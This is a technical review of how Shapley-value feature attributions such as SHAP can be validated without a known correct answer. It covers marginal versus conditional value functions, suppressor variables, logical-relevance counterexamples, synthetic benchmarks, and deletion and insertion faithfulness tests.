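# Validating Shapley-value attribution when the true relevance of features is unknown

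## Shapley attribution and why real data supply no correct answer

Feature attribution divides one output of a predictive model among its inputs. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of diabetes from blood glucose, age, body mass index (BMI) and a few other measurements. An attribution method gives each measurement a score. A positive score for glucose means that this patient's glucose raised the estimate relative to some starting point, and a negative score means that it lowered it. People need such methods for models like neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which have far too many parameters for anyone to work out each input's contribution by inspecting them.

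One family of methods uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share what it earns together. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) explain how to apply the rule to a model by treating the features as the players, the model as the game and the prediction as the payout.

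### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

Shapley attribution needs a value function v(S), which gives the value of the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For example, a model with two features might have v(none) = 0, v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2 and v(both) = 10. If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 4, and feature 2 then contributes the remaining 6. If feature 2 is added first, it contributes 2, and feature 1 then contributes 8. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so feature 1 gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 and feature 2 gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

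For d features, with N the set of all of them, the value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature i adds to the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. With two features, both fractions are 1/2, which gives the averages above.

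Shapley started from four conditions that a fair division ought to meet.

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(all) − v(none). Here 6 + 4 = 10.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

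Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions, and the two-feature game shows why. The game is the sum of three simpler games: one worth 4 whenever feature 1 is present, one worth 2 whenever feature 2 is present, and one worth 4 only when both are. Efficiency and the dummy condition assign the first game's 4 to feature 1 and the second game's 2 to feature 2. Symmetry splits the third game's 4 equally. Linearity requires adding these amounts, which gives 6 to feature 1 and 4 to feature 2, as before. Every finite game can be split this way, though some of the values may be negative, so the four conditions determine the attribution for every such game.

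The theorem guarantees a unique division of a given game, but not that the game was the right one to choose. In the example, the model's prediction and its average output fix v(both) and v(none), but v(1) = 4 and v(2) = 2 depend on a decision about what it means for a feature to be unknown. If that decision had made v(1) equal to 2, the shares would have been 5 and 5, which still add up to 10 and satisfy all four conditions. With d features, 2^d − 2 of the numbers in the formula depend on this decision.

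*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives an example with a completely transparent model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. If an unknown feature takes the value 0, neither input contributes anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. If the comparison point is instead (1, 0), feature 1 is the same at both points, so feature 2 gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey describe this as disagreement without error. The choice of value function therefore changes the attributions, and the axioms do not determine which one to use.

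In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework built on this rule, and most users now meet Shapley values through its software. SHAP writes a prediction as a base value plus one Shapley value per feature. Computing these exactly requires the value of every possible set of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which already means more than a million sets. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, evaluates the model on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. If it used every set, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly. By default, it replaces the features outside each set with values from a reference dataset, ignoring any dependence between those features and the ones in the set. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

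### Four explanations of one prediction

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four attribution methods on a single prediction from a neural network. The network predicts diabetes on the Pima Indians dataset, a widely used set of medical records. It classed the patient, who was 37 and had a glucose reading of 154 and a BMI of 31.3, as diabetic.

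| Method | How it works | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Measures how steeply the output changes with each input | The diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history, matters most and points towards diabetes |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values | Glucose matters most and points towards diabetes; BMI points away from it |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the patient | Glucose and BMI point towards diabetes; insulin points away |
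| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a reference input | Glucose and BMI point towards diabetes; blood pressure points away |

Three of the four give glucose a prominent positive role. But SHAP and LIME give BMI opposite signs, so a doctor cannot tell from them whether this patient's weight counted for or against the diagnosis. Such disagreement is not limited to this patient. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

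The four methods make different assumptions about what a feature is being compared with, so they may disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share those assumptions. That is a fair point, but even if all four answers were exact, someone would still have to decide which one answers the doctor's question. And if one came from a poor approximation or a programming error, the output would not show it. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of roughly 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, in which one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence that its method worked and one in seven ran a user study. They propose a metric that doesn't need a reference answer.

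### Why a test set does not settle it

The network's predictions are easier to check than its attributions. A researcher can hold back some patients during training, run the network on them and count how often it matches the recorded diagnosis. But the records contain no value for how much of a prediction came from BMI. No clinic could have recorded one, because it depends on a network that did not exist when the clinic took the measurements, and it may change if someone retrains the network.

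Two models can predict equally well while relying on different features, so good predictions do not determine the correct attribution. Suppose two columns of a dataset always hold the same number, and two models make identical predictions on every row, one using only the first column and the other only the second. An accurate attribution must credit a different column for each model. Exact duplicates are an extreme case of a more general problem. A group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently inside is called a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, illustrate it with two linear models that make similar predictions, one with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, the other with 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature has about 2.3 times the weight of the second in one model and about 1.7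 times in the other, and the labels cannot be used to tell which weighting a given model has learned.

Asking experts to mark the right features has the same problem. Someone can outline the bird in a photograph, but a classifier that has mostly seen such birds against one kind of background may be relying on the background. For that reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with heat maps for image classifiers, calls the ground truth for explanations on real data "fundamentally ill-defined". In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model has learned a pattern no human yet knows, or accept a wrong one because it looks sensible. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare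 the situation to judging a clustering algorithm when nobody knows the true clusters, so that the result can only be scored by its internal properties.

Anyone with access to a network can run it on any input, and for a given network and a fully specified value function the Shapley values are definite numbers, even if they take a long time to compute. But some value functions depend on how the features vary together, for instance on how BMI is distributed among patients with a glucose reading of 154, and this can only be estimated from real data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that many objective scores cannot be computed on real datasets because the process behind the data is unknown. A user may also care less about the network than about diabetes, and want to know which measurements carry information about the disease. Access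 to the network cannot answer that question, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) observes that real datasets do not reveal the true set of important features.

### The known-answer experiment

The usual solution is to simulate data. Brandsæter and Glad (2020) made an early case for this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that because the quality of an explanation is hard to verify, one should simulate data from a known function and check whether the explanations match it. The players in their Shapley calculation were blocks of training data rather than features, but the same reasoning applies to features. They generated an outcome as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ plus noise, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on it, and included one block of data twice. By the symmetry condition the two copies should receive equal Shapley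 values, and apart from sampling variation they did. This was good evidence that the algorithm computed what it was meant to compute, but a test with identical blocks cannot show whether that was the right thing to compute.

A known-answer experiment has six parts: a generator, a model, a reference answer, an attribution method, a score and an inference to real data. The first five are explicit in the benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026). The generator is a program that draws 5,000 rows with 20 features and assigns each row to one of three classes by a rule the researchers wrote. The model is a neural network trained on four fifths of the rows. For the dataset with a linear rule, a feature's correct share is the absolute value of its weight times its difference from its average, divided by the total of these values over the five features in the rule. With only two features, one with weight 2 and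 1 unit from its average, the other with weight 1 and 3 units from its average, the correct shares would be 2/5 and 3/5. SHAP and competing methods are then applied to the same saved network, and the score measures how close each comes to the reference answer, averaged over four repetitions with fresh data.

The reference answer can also be a Shapley value itself. In *CAS* (2026), the players are three interventions that can each be on or off, and the generator is an explicit equation for the outcome, with an effect for each intervention and an extra term for each pair. The three interventions form only eight possible sets, so every set can be evaluated exactly. Suppose the value of a set is the expected outcome with only those interventions on, minus the expected outcome with all of them off. For a case whose background variables are all zero, in the benchmark's middle setting, the separate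 effects are 1, 0.35 and 0.55. The first and second interventions together add another 0.9, and the second and third together subtract 0.75. Splitting each joint term equally between its two interventions gives Shapley values of 1.45, 0.425 and 0.175. The benchmark compares exact allocations like these with those from a random forest trained only on the simulated data.

A test with a known reference answer can fail at any step, most obviously when the model learns from the generated data. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a trained network may not use the features that researchers chose to determine the label. In *AGOP-IxG*, the reference answer describes the rule that generated the data, while SHAP describes the network. The network misclassified about 79 of 1,000 test rows on the linear dataset and about 160 on the one with interactions. The researchers sensibly scored only the rows it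 classified correctly, but a network can predict the right class without following the rule that generated the data. When SHAP doesn't match the reference answer, the fault may therefore lie with SHAP or with what the network learned.

A validation result can depend as much on the details of the test as on the method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of inputs that differ by a known edit, and tests whether it ranks the edited features above randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. Someone who tested only removals would therefore have thought SHAP useless, despite its favourable result on insertions.

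Researchers usually run simulations to draw conclusions about real data. Olsen and colleagues use simulated data to measure how precisely different algorithms estimate one type of Shapley value, add some experiments on real datasets, and end with recommendations for practitioners. They recommend parametric methods when one can specify the data's distribution almost correctly, and generative methods or suitable regressions when one cannot. The argument for such advice is roughly that a method that recovers the known correct attribution in simulations, across conditions resembling those of real data, can probably also recover the correct attribution on real data, where nobody can observe it. Success in simulation would therefore partly validate the method for real use.

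Haufe and colleagues favour benchmarks on simulated data but grant them only "partial validation", since no set of simulations can cover every realistic configuration. They also hold that a benchmark can invalidate an approach through a counterexample. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that a method always works, provided the rest of the test is sound, whereas a success has to be extrapolated to cases nobody simulated. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* describes a trade-off between realistic data and an available ground truth, and acknowledges that a gap between synthetic and real data almost certainly remains. Researchers can narrow part of this gap by copying the averages and correlations of a real dataset. But attribution depends most directly on the rule connecting features to outcome, and researchers cannot directly compare the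 simulated rule with the real one because the real one is unknown.

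## What a Shapley attribution could be correct about

A researcher who knows everything about a simulation must still decide what the reference answer should describe. It could describe the exact Shapley values of a stated game, meaning a particular model, input and value function. It could describe the features for which changing the value changes the model's output. Or it could describe the features that are related to the outcome in the data, regardless of how the model uses them. These three targets can differ even when the model has only two features, the model is perfect and everything is computed exactly.

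### A perfect model that needs an uninformative feature

Let the outcome y be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The feature x₂ is noise, drawn independently of y from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x₁ is y + x₂. The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise and recovers y exactly.

Guessing y from x₂ alone is no better than chance. The sign of x₁ alone matches y about 84% of the time, and the two features together give y with certainty. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no relation to the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for the patient's age.

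When x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the output is 1. The average output over all cases is 0, so the attributions to the two features must sum to 1. The split between them depends on the value we assign to the model's output when one feature is unknown, and there are two common ways to choose that value.

The marginal value function keeps the known features at their observed values, draws the unknown ones from their overall distribution and averages the outputs:

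$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here S̄ stands for the features outside S, lower-case x for observed values and capital X for random ones. If only x₁ is known, the value is 0.5 minus the average of x₂. If only x₂ is known, the value is the average of x₁ plus 0.5. Both values equal 0.5.

The conditional value function also averages over the unknown features, but it draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

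$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If x₁ = 0.5, then x₂ can only be −0.5 (when y is +1) or 1.5 (when y is −1). The noise is about 2.7 times as likely to be near −0.5 as near 1.5, so the two cases have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its average is 0.46. In general, the average is tanh(x₁). If x₂ is the only known feature, y is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the value is 0.

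| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Value with only x₁ known | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Value with only x₂ known | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | 0.5 | 0.27 |

A researcher interested in the outcome rather than the model might reject both columns and argue that x₂ should get nothing, because it is unrelated to y and x₁ is the only relevant feature. The prediction therefore has three defensible reference answers, and a test that adopts one of them will fail a method that correctly computes another.

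The disagreement can be much larger than in this case. If x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1.5, the output is again 1. The marginal Shapley values are −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, and the conditional ones are 0.27 and 0.73. The reading x₁ happened to have the wrong sign, and x₂ corrected it, so both methods give the suppressor the larger share. Looking only at the highest-ranked features would not help here.

### The case for marginal and for conditional values

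The two value functions agree when the features are independent, so the choice between them matters only when features are dependent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which is hard to compute, and used the marginal one as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that trying to improve it was a mistake because the marginal value function was already the right one.

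Their argument distinguishes a property of a person or object from the number someone enters for it into the model. Two properties may vary together in the world because they share a cause, but the model's output depends only on the numbers in its input fields, and anyone can change one field without changing the others. To find the effect of setting x₁ to 0.5, one should therefore average the output over the overall distribution of x₂. In causal inference, setting x₁ in this way is called an intervention, as opposed to an observation. The argument assumes only that the inputs determine the output, so it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world.

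Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the model f = x₁ and two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, learning x₂ reveals x₁ and raises the conditional value from 1/2 to 1. So x₂ gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/4, the same as x₁, although it is not in the model's formula. Its marginal Shapley value is 0.

This is consistent with the dummy condition, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Shapley's conditions apply to the game, not the model, and x₂ does add something in the conditional game. Symmetry also applies to the game, so two features that have the same role in the model can get different attributions. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model f = x₁ + x₂ with two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 nine times out of ten and x₂ is 2 half the time. When both are 2, x₁ gets 0.1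 and x₂ gets 0.5 under either value function. Other researchers had objected to this difference. Janzing and colleagues defend it by arguing that a value close to its average explains little of why the output is above average, which seems right.

Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same conditional values. This holds even if one model uses only the first of two duplicate columns and the other uses only the second. A researcher therefore cannot tell from conditional values which column a model uses. In the running example, every model that predicts y perfectly gets 0.73 and 0.27, whatever its formula.

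Marginal values have this ability, but they rely on unrealistic inputs. If x₁ = 0.5, the marginal calculation may pair it with x₂ = 2, which gives an output of −1.5. No real case has that combination, and the model outputs only 1 or −1 on real cases. The damage is limited in a linear model, but a neural network has not been trained on impossible combinations, and its outputs for them may have little relation to its outputs for real people.

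Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. They recommend marginal values, which they call interventional, for questions about a particular model, and conditional values, which they call observational, for questions about the process behind the data. One example is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not receive BMI, so BMI's marginal value is zero, but its conditional value is not, because BMI is correlated with features the model does receive. Someone auditing the model's code would call this nonzero value an error, but it might be useful to someone worried that a model indirectly relies on a feature its designers deliberately left out, although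 Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal this.

Their case for marginal values concerns loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's actual model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. However, in a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

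$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

This is exactly how much the output changes when someone resets that feature to its average. For logistic regression, the output is the log odds of default. The result was almost inevitable. It shows what marginal values are for, but it is weak evidence that they are better in any wider sense.

The case for conditional values comes from cancer biology. The researchers used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and chose 40 at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. At every position in the list, ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. A biologist choosing genes for the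 next experiment would want the conditional ranking, since a gene that the lasso happened to drop may be just as promising as the one it kept.

But part of that advantage came from the choice of model. When the researchers switched to an elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, marginal values also reflected the correlations better. In this experiment, the conditional value function was partly compensating for model error, the gap between the features that matter in the data and those the model had learned to use.

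### Whether an important feature must be related to the outcome

Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the data" might suggest that conditional values pick out the features related to the outcome. In the running example they do not, because x₂ gets 0.27. Haufe and colleagues want to exclude such results. They propose a requirement called the statistical association property:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

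If a method gives feature j an importance score eⱼ that is reliably different from zero, that feature must be statistically associated with the outcome. A method can give zero to an associated feature without violating this requirement. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both violate it in the running example. Following an earlier experiment with artificial images, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives formulas from a more general version of the same model. According to these formulas, many other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, also violate the requirement.

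Haufe and colleagues regard the property as necessary, though not sufficient, for the main purposes of attribution. Without it, a doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may reject a sound model. A scientist may spend years on a gene that has no connection with the condition. Someone looking for a treatment may manipulate a variable that changes the model's output but does nothing for the patient. They also discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. A regulator would judge these two uses very differently, but could not tell them apart from an attribution score.

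A non-zero attribution to x₂ can still be correct as a description of the model, because the model uses x₂. If someone replaced x₂ with 0 in every row, the model would output x₁ alone, and the sign of its output would be right only 84% of the time. An attribution of zero would therefore mislead an engineer deciding whether to keep paying for the sensor that measures x₂. Chen and colleagues think that most people who apply attribution methods want to understand the model itself, and for that purpose a non-zero score is correct. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer may want a list of the features a model uses, to remove the rest, but they hold that no single explanation can serve the developer, the doctor and the regulator.

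But they also question what it means to use a feature. Suppose the source of the noise becomes stronger by 1. Then x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1, and the output stays the same. Across the whole dataset the output has no relation to x₂, and in that sense the model is built to ignore it. If someone instead edits only the x₂ field, the output falls by 1. Both statements about the model are true, but the first lets x₁ change with x₂, as it would in the world, while the second holds x₁ fixed. Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal values applies to the second case, where x₂ is changed alone. A marginal score of 0.5 for x₂ is therefore an accurate description of the program, though it is misleading if read as a finding about the disease.

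Some value functions do give the suppressor zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* considers one based on R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains, which measures accuracy over the whole dataset rather than for a single prediction. Crediting each feature with its weight in the full model times its correlation with the outcome gives x₂ zero, because its correlation is zero. But fitting a new model to every set of features, as the inventors of this approach intended, gives x₂ a non-zero share. In the running example, a linear model explains half of the variation with x₁ alone, none with x₂ alone and all of it with both, so the Shapley values are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

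The statistical association property also excludes some features that clearly matter. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and y is their product. Neither feature is associated with y on its own, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge more generally that judging features one at a time misses information that exists only in their combination.

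They conclude that correct attribution requires causal knowledge, and a small change to the product example supports this. Let y and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let x₁ be their product. Every combination of the three values is exactly as frequent as before, and multiplying x₁ by x₂ still gives y. However, x₂ is no longer one of the two causes of y and now only distorts x₁, a measurement of y. The data and the model are the same in both situations, so no calculation from them alone could tell the two apart.

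Martin and Haufe's example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. They simulate the glucose reading as 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes, because a patient who has eaten a lot may have a high reading without being diabetic. This is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become correlated among cases that share the same effect. Someone reading the attribution might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

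Their remedy is a modified Shapley value, which measures what one feature adds while treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand. A glucose reading set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. In the running example, the modified values are 0.73 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They add up to 0.73 instead of 1, so the method violates efficiency, one of Shapley's four conditions. It also requires knowledge of which variables cause which, which is always available in a simulation but rarely in a real dataset.

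### Features that a prediction does not logically need

The disputes so far arise because features depend on one another, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raised an objection that applies even when features are independent. Their objection uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their observed values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

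Their example has three binary features. The model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it outputs x₂, which is 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this output and no other minimal set does, so x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8.

The calculation assumes that all eight inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2. If x₃ is the first feature to become known, the average rises to 3/4, because x₁ could still be 0, in which case x₃ would determine the output. If x₂ is already known, learning x₃ raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. Once x₁ is known, x₃ adds nothing. Of the six possible orders, x₃ comes before x₁ in three and adds 1/4 each time, so its Shapley value is 1/8. A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0, as x₁ does for the input (1, 1, 1). Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same here because the features are independent.

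Such cases also exist among larger models. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that for any number of features from four up, there is a model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Their four-feature model outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 keeps it at 0 whatever the value of x₄, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, and the others get −0.12 each.

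The proof does not show how often this happens. Huang and Marques-Silva give minimum numbers of models for other kinds of mismatch, but not for an irrelevant feature ranking highest. For an irrelevant feature with a non-zero Shapley value, the minimum is roughly 250 of the 65,536 possible models with four binary features, and that minimum proportion shrinks rapidly as features are added. They describe their minimums as loose, and the true numbers may be far higher. In a computer search of small models for the earlier paper, they found such mismatches to be "not at all uncommon".

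Shapley values measure how far each feature moves the output from its average. For someone who does not yet know x₁, learning that x₃ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely, so 1/8 is the right score for x₃ by that measure. The proof refutes the belief that a non-zero score means the prediction depended on the feature, or that a zero means it did not. People do hold that belief. For example, Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim from earlier work on Shapley explanations that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

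In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the two researchers at first called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", along with any tool based on it. They narrowed this criticism in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), which attributes the problem entirely to the value function and defends the Shapley value itself.

Their example is a model with two binary features. If x₁ is 1, it outputs 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0, while that of x₂ is 1/4. The average output rises from 3/4 to 1 if x₁ becomes known first and falls from 5/4 to 1 if it becomes known after x₂, so the two changes cancel out.

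Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a simpler value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this value function, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the switch example, x₁ and x₂ get 1/2 each and x₃ gets 0. The researchers prove that a feature's new score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The new scores are the Shapley values of a different game, and they still satisfy all four conditions.

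For some classes of model, ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but the new scores that carry the guarantee are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely to exist. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a value function that takes less computation, the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. On six small decision trees from the earlier counterexamples, with 112 possible inputs in total, they counted 43 cases in which the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and none with this value function. However, it has no guarantee, and the researchers chose those trees because SHAP was known to do badly on them.

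The group still held this view in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), where they write that SHAP can mislead because of its value function. But their corrected scores would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues. In the running example, neither x₁ nor x₂ guarantees the output of 1 without the other, so both are relevant in the logical sense. Each gets a corrected score of 1/2, which gives the suppressor as much credit as the only feature related to the outcome.

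## Checks on real data that need no reference answer

Researchers can test whether an attribution behaves as a correct one should, even when the correct one is unknown. For example, if glucose drove a prediction, replacing the glucose reading should change the prediction. Two halves of the same dataset should also give similar attributions. Researchers have turned several such expectations into scores, but most of these expectations fail in some ordinary cases.

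### Deletion and insertion curves

Most of these scores are faithfulness metrics, which measure how much the model's output changes when someone alters the features an attribution ranks highly. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces features with a neutral value one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and restores the original values in the same order, so a large area is better. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) describe a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, which means roughly 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier stopped recognizing the bird.

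Hama and colleagues adapted the two tests to models that predict a number from a table of features. They compared six attribution methods on house prices in Bangalore and particle physics data from CERN, and KernelSHAP scored best overall. They also showed that ranking features by Shapley value gives the best possible score if the model is a sum of separate effects. In such a model, replacing a feature changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, and the Shapley value equals that amount. The ranking is also optimal for an increasing function of such a sum, which includes logistic regression.

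Inserting features in order of their exact Shapley values need not give the largest area under the curve when the model is not additive. Suppose a model outputs 6 if either x₁ or x₂ is 1, plus 2 if x₃ is 1, and the neutral value of each feature is 0. When all three features are 1, the output is 8 and the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 6, 6 and 8, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is present. Inserting x₃ second gives 6, 8 and 8, which is a larger area. A method that wrongly ranked x₃ second, above x₂, would therefore score better on this test than the exact Shapley values.

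The result also depends on the neutral value. Zero is a poor choice for blood glucose, since no living patient has that reading. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably between zeros, averages, random noise and shuffled pixels.

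They proved this happens even with linear models. For example, if two features have weights 1 and 3 and values 5 and 1, replacing the first with zero changes the output by 5, and replacing the second changes it by 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second feature now matters more. Replacing features with zeros favours methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value, such as Integrated Gradients, while adding this kind of noise favours plain gradients, which report only the weight. By the same reasoning, replacing features with their averages favours marginal Shapley values, as in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues.

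Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still very unlike anything in the training data. A method could therefore score well by quickly making a strange image look normal to the classifier. None of the standard replacements they tried removed information from a photograph without making it unnatural.

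### Why a fidelity score favours one explainer

Rawal and colleagues derive a more general form of this problem. Consider a metric that takes a case x, generates a set N(x) of altered copies, and uses the attribution to predict what the model m will output for each copy n. The prediction is m(x) + I(x)·(n − x), where I(x) lists the importance of each feature per unit of change. If F measures the gap between this prediction and the model's actual output, the average loss over a dataset of M cases is

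$$\ell(I) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{n \in N(x)} F\big(m(n),\; m(x) + I(x)\cdot(n-x)\big)$$

The importances for one case appear only in that case's own part of the sum. The total is therefore as small as possible when each part is as small as possible, which means choosing

$$I^*(x) = \arg\min_{I} \sum_{n \in N(x)} F\big(m(n),\; m(x) + I\cdot(n-x)\big)$$

But this formula is an attribution method, and by construction no other method can beat it on this metric. If F is the squared error and the copies are made by adding Gaussian noise to x, the formula is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient. If the copies instead replace sets of features with their averages, and each set has its SHAP weight, multiplying each importance by the feature's difference from its average gives SHAP's values.

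The model that multiplies two inputs shows that SHAP and the gradient each fit their own neighbourhood better. Let both inputs be 1 and use 0 as the replacement. The model outputs 0 for all the altered copies, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). SHAP's weights force an exact match at (0, 0), so the two importances must add up to 1, and setting both to 1/2 makes the errors at the other two points smallest. The gradient gives each feature an importance of 1, which predicts −1 at (0, 0) instead of 0. But for tiny changes around (1, 1), the gradient is almost exact, while SHAP's importances predict only about half of the change.

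Such a score can still reveal estimation error, because a SHAP implementation without it would reach the minimum on SHAP's own neighbourhood. But a perfect score there is not evidence that this neighbourhood was the right choice.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a neural network explainer to produce pixel rankings that score well on insertion and deletion. Averaged over four image classifiers, the difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves was 0.494, against 0.455 for the next best method and 0.343 for a gradient-based version of SHAP. The explainer came fifth on one classifier, possibly because it predicts a ranking for each new image instead of optimising that ranking directly.

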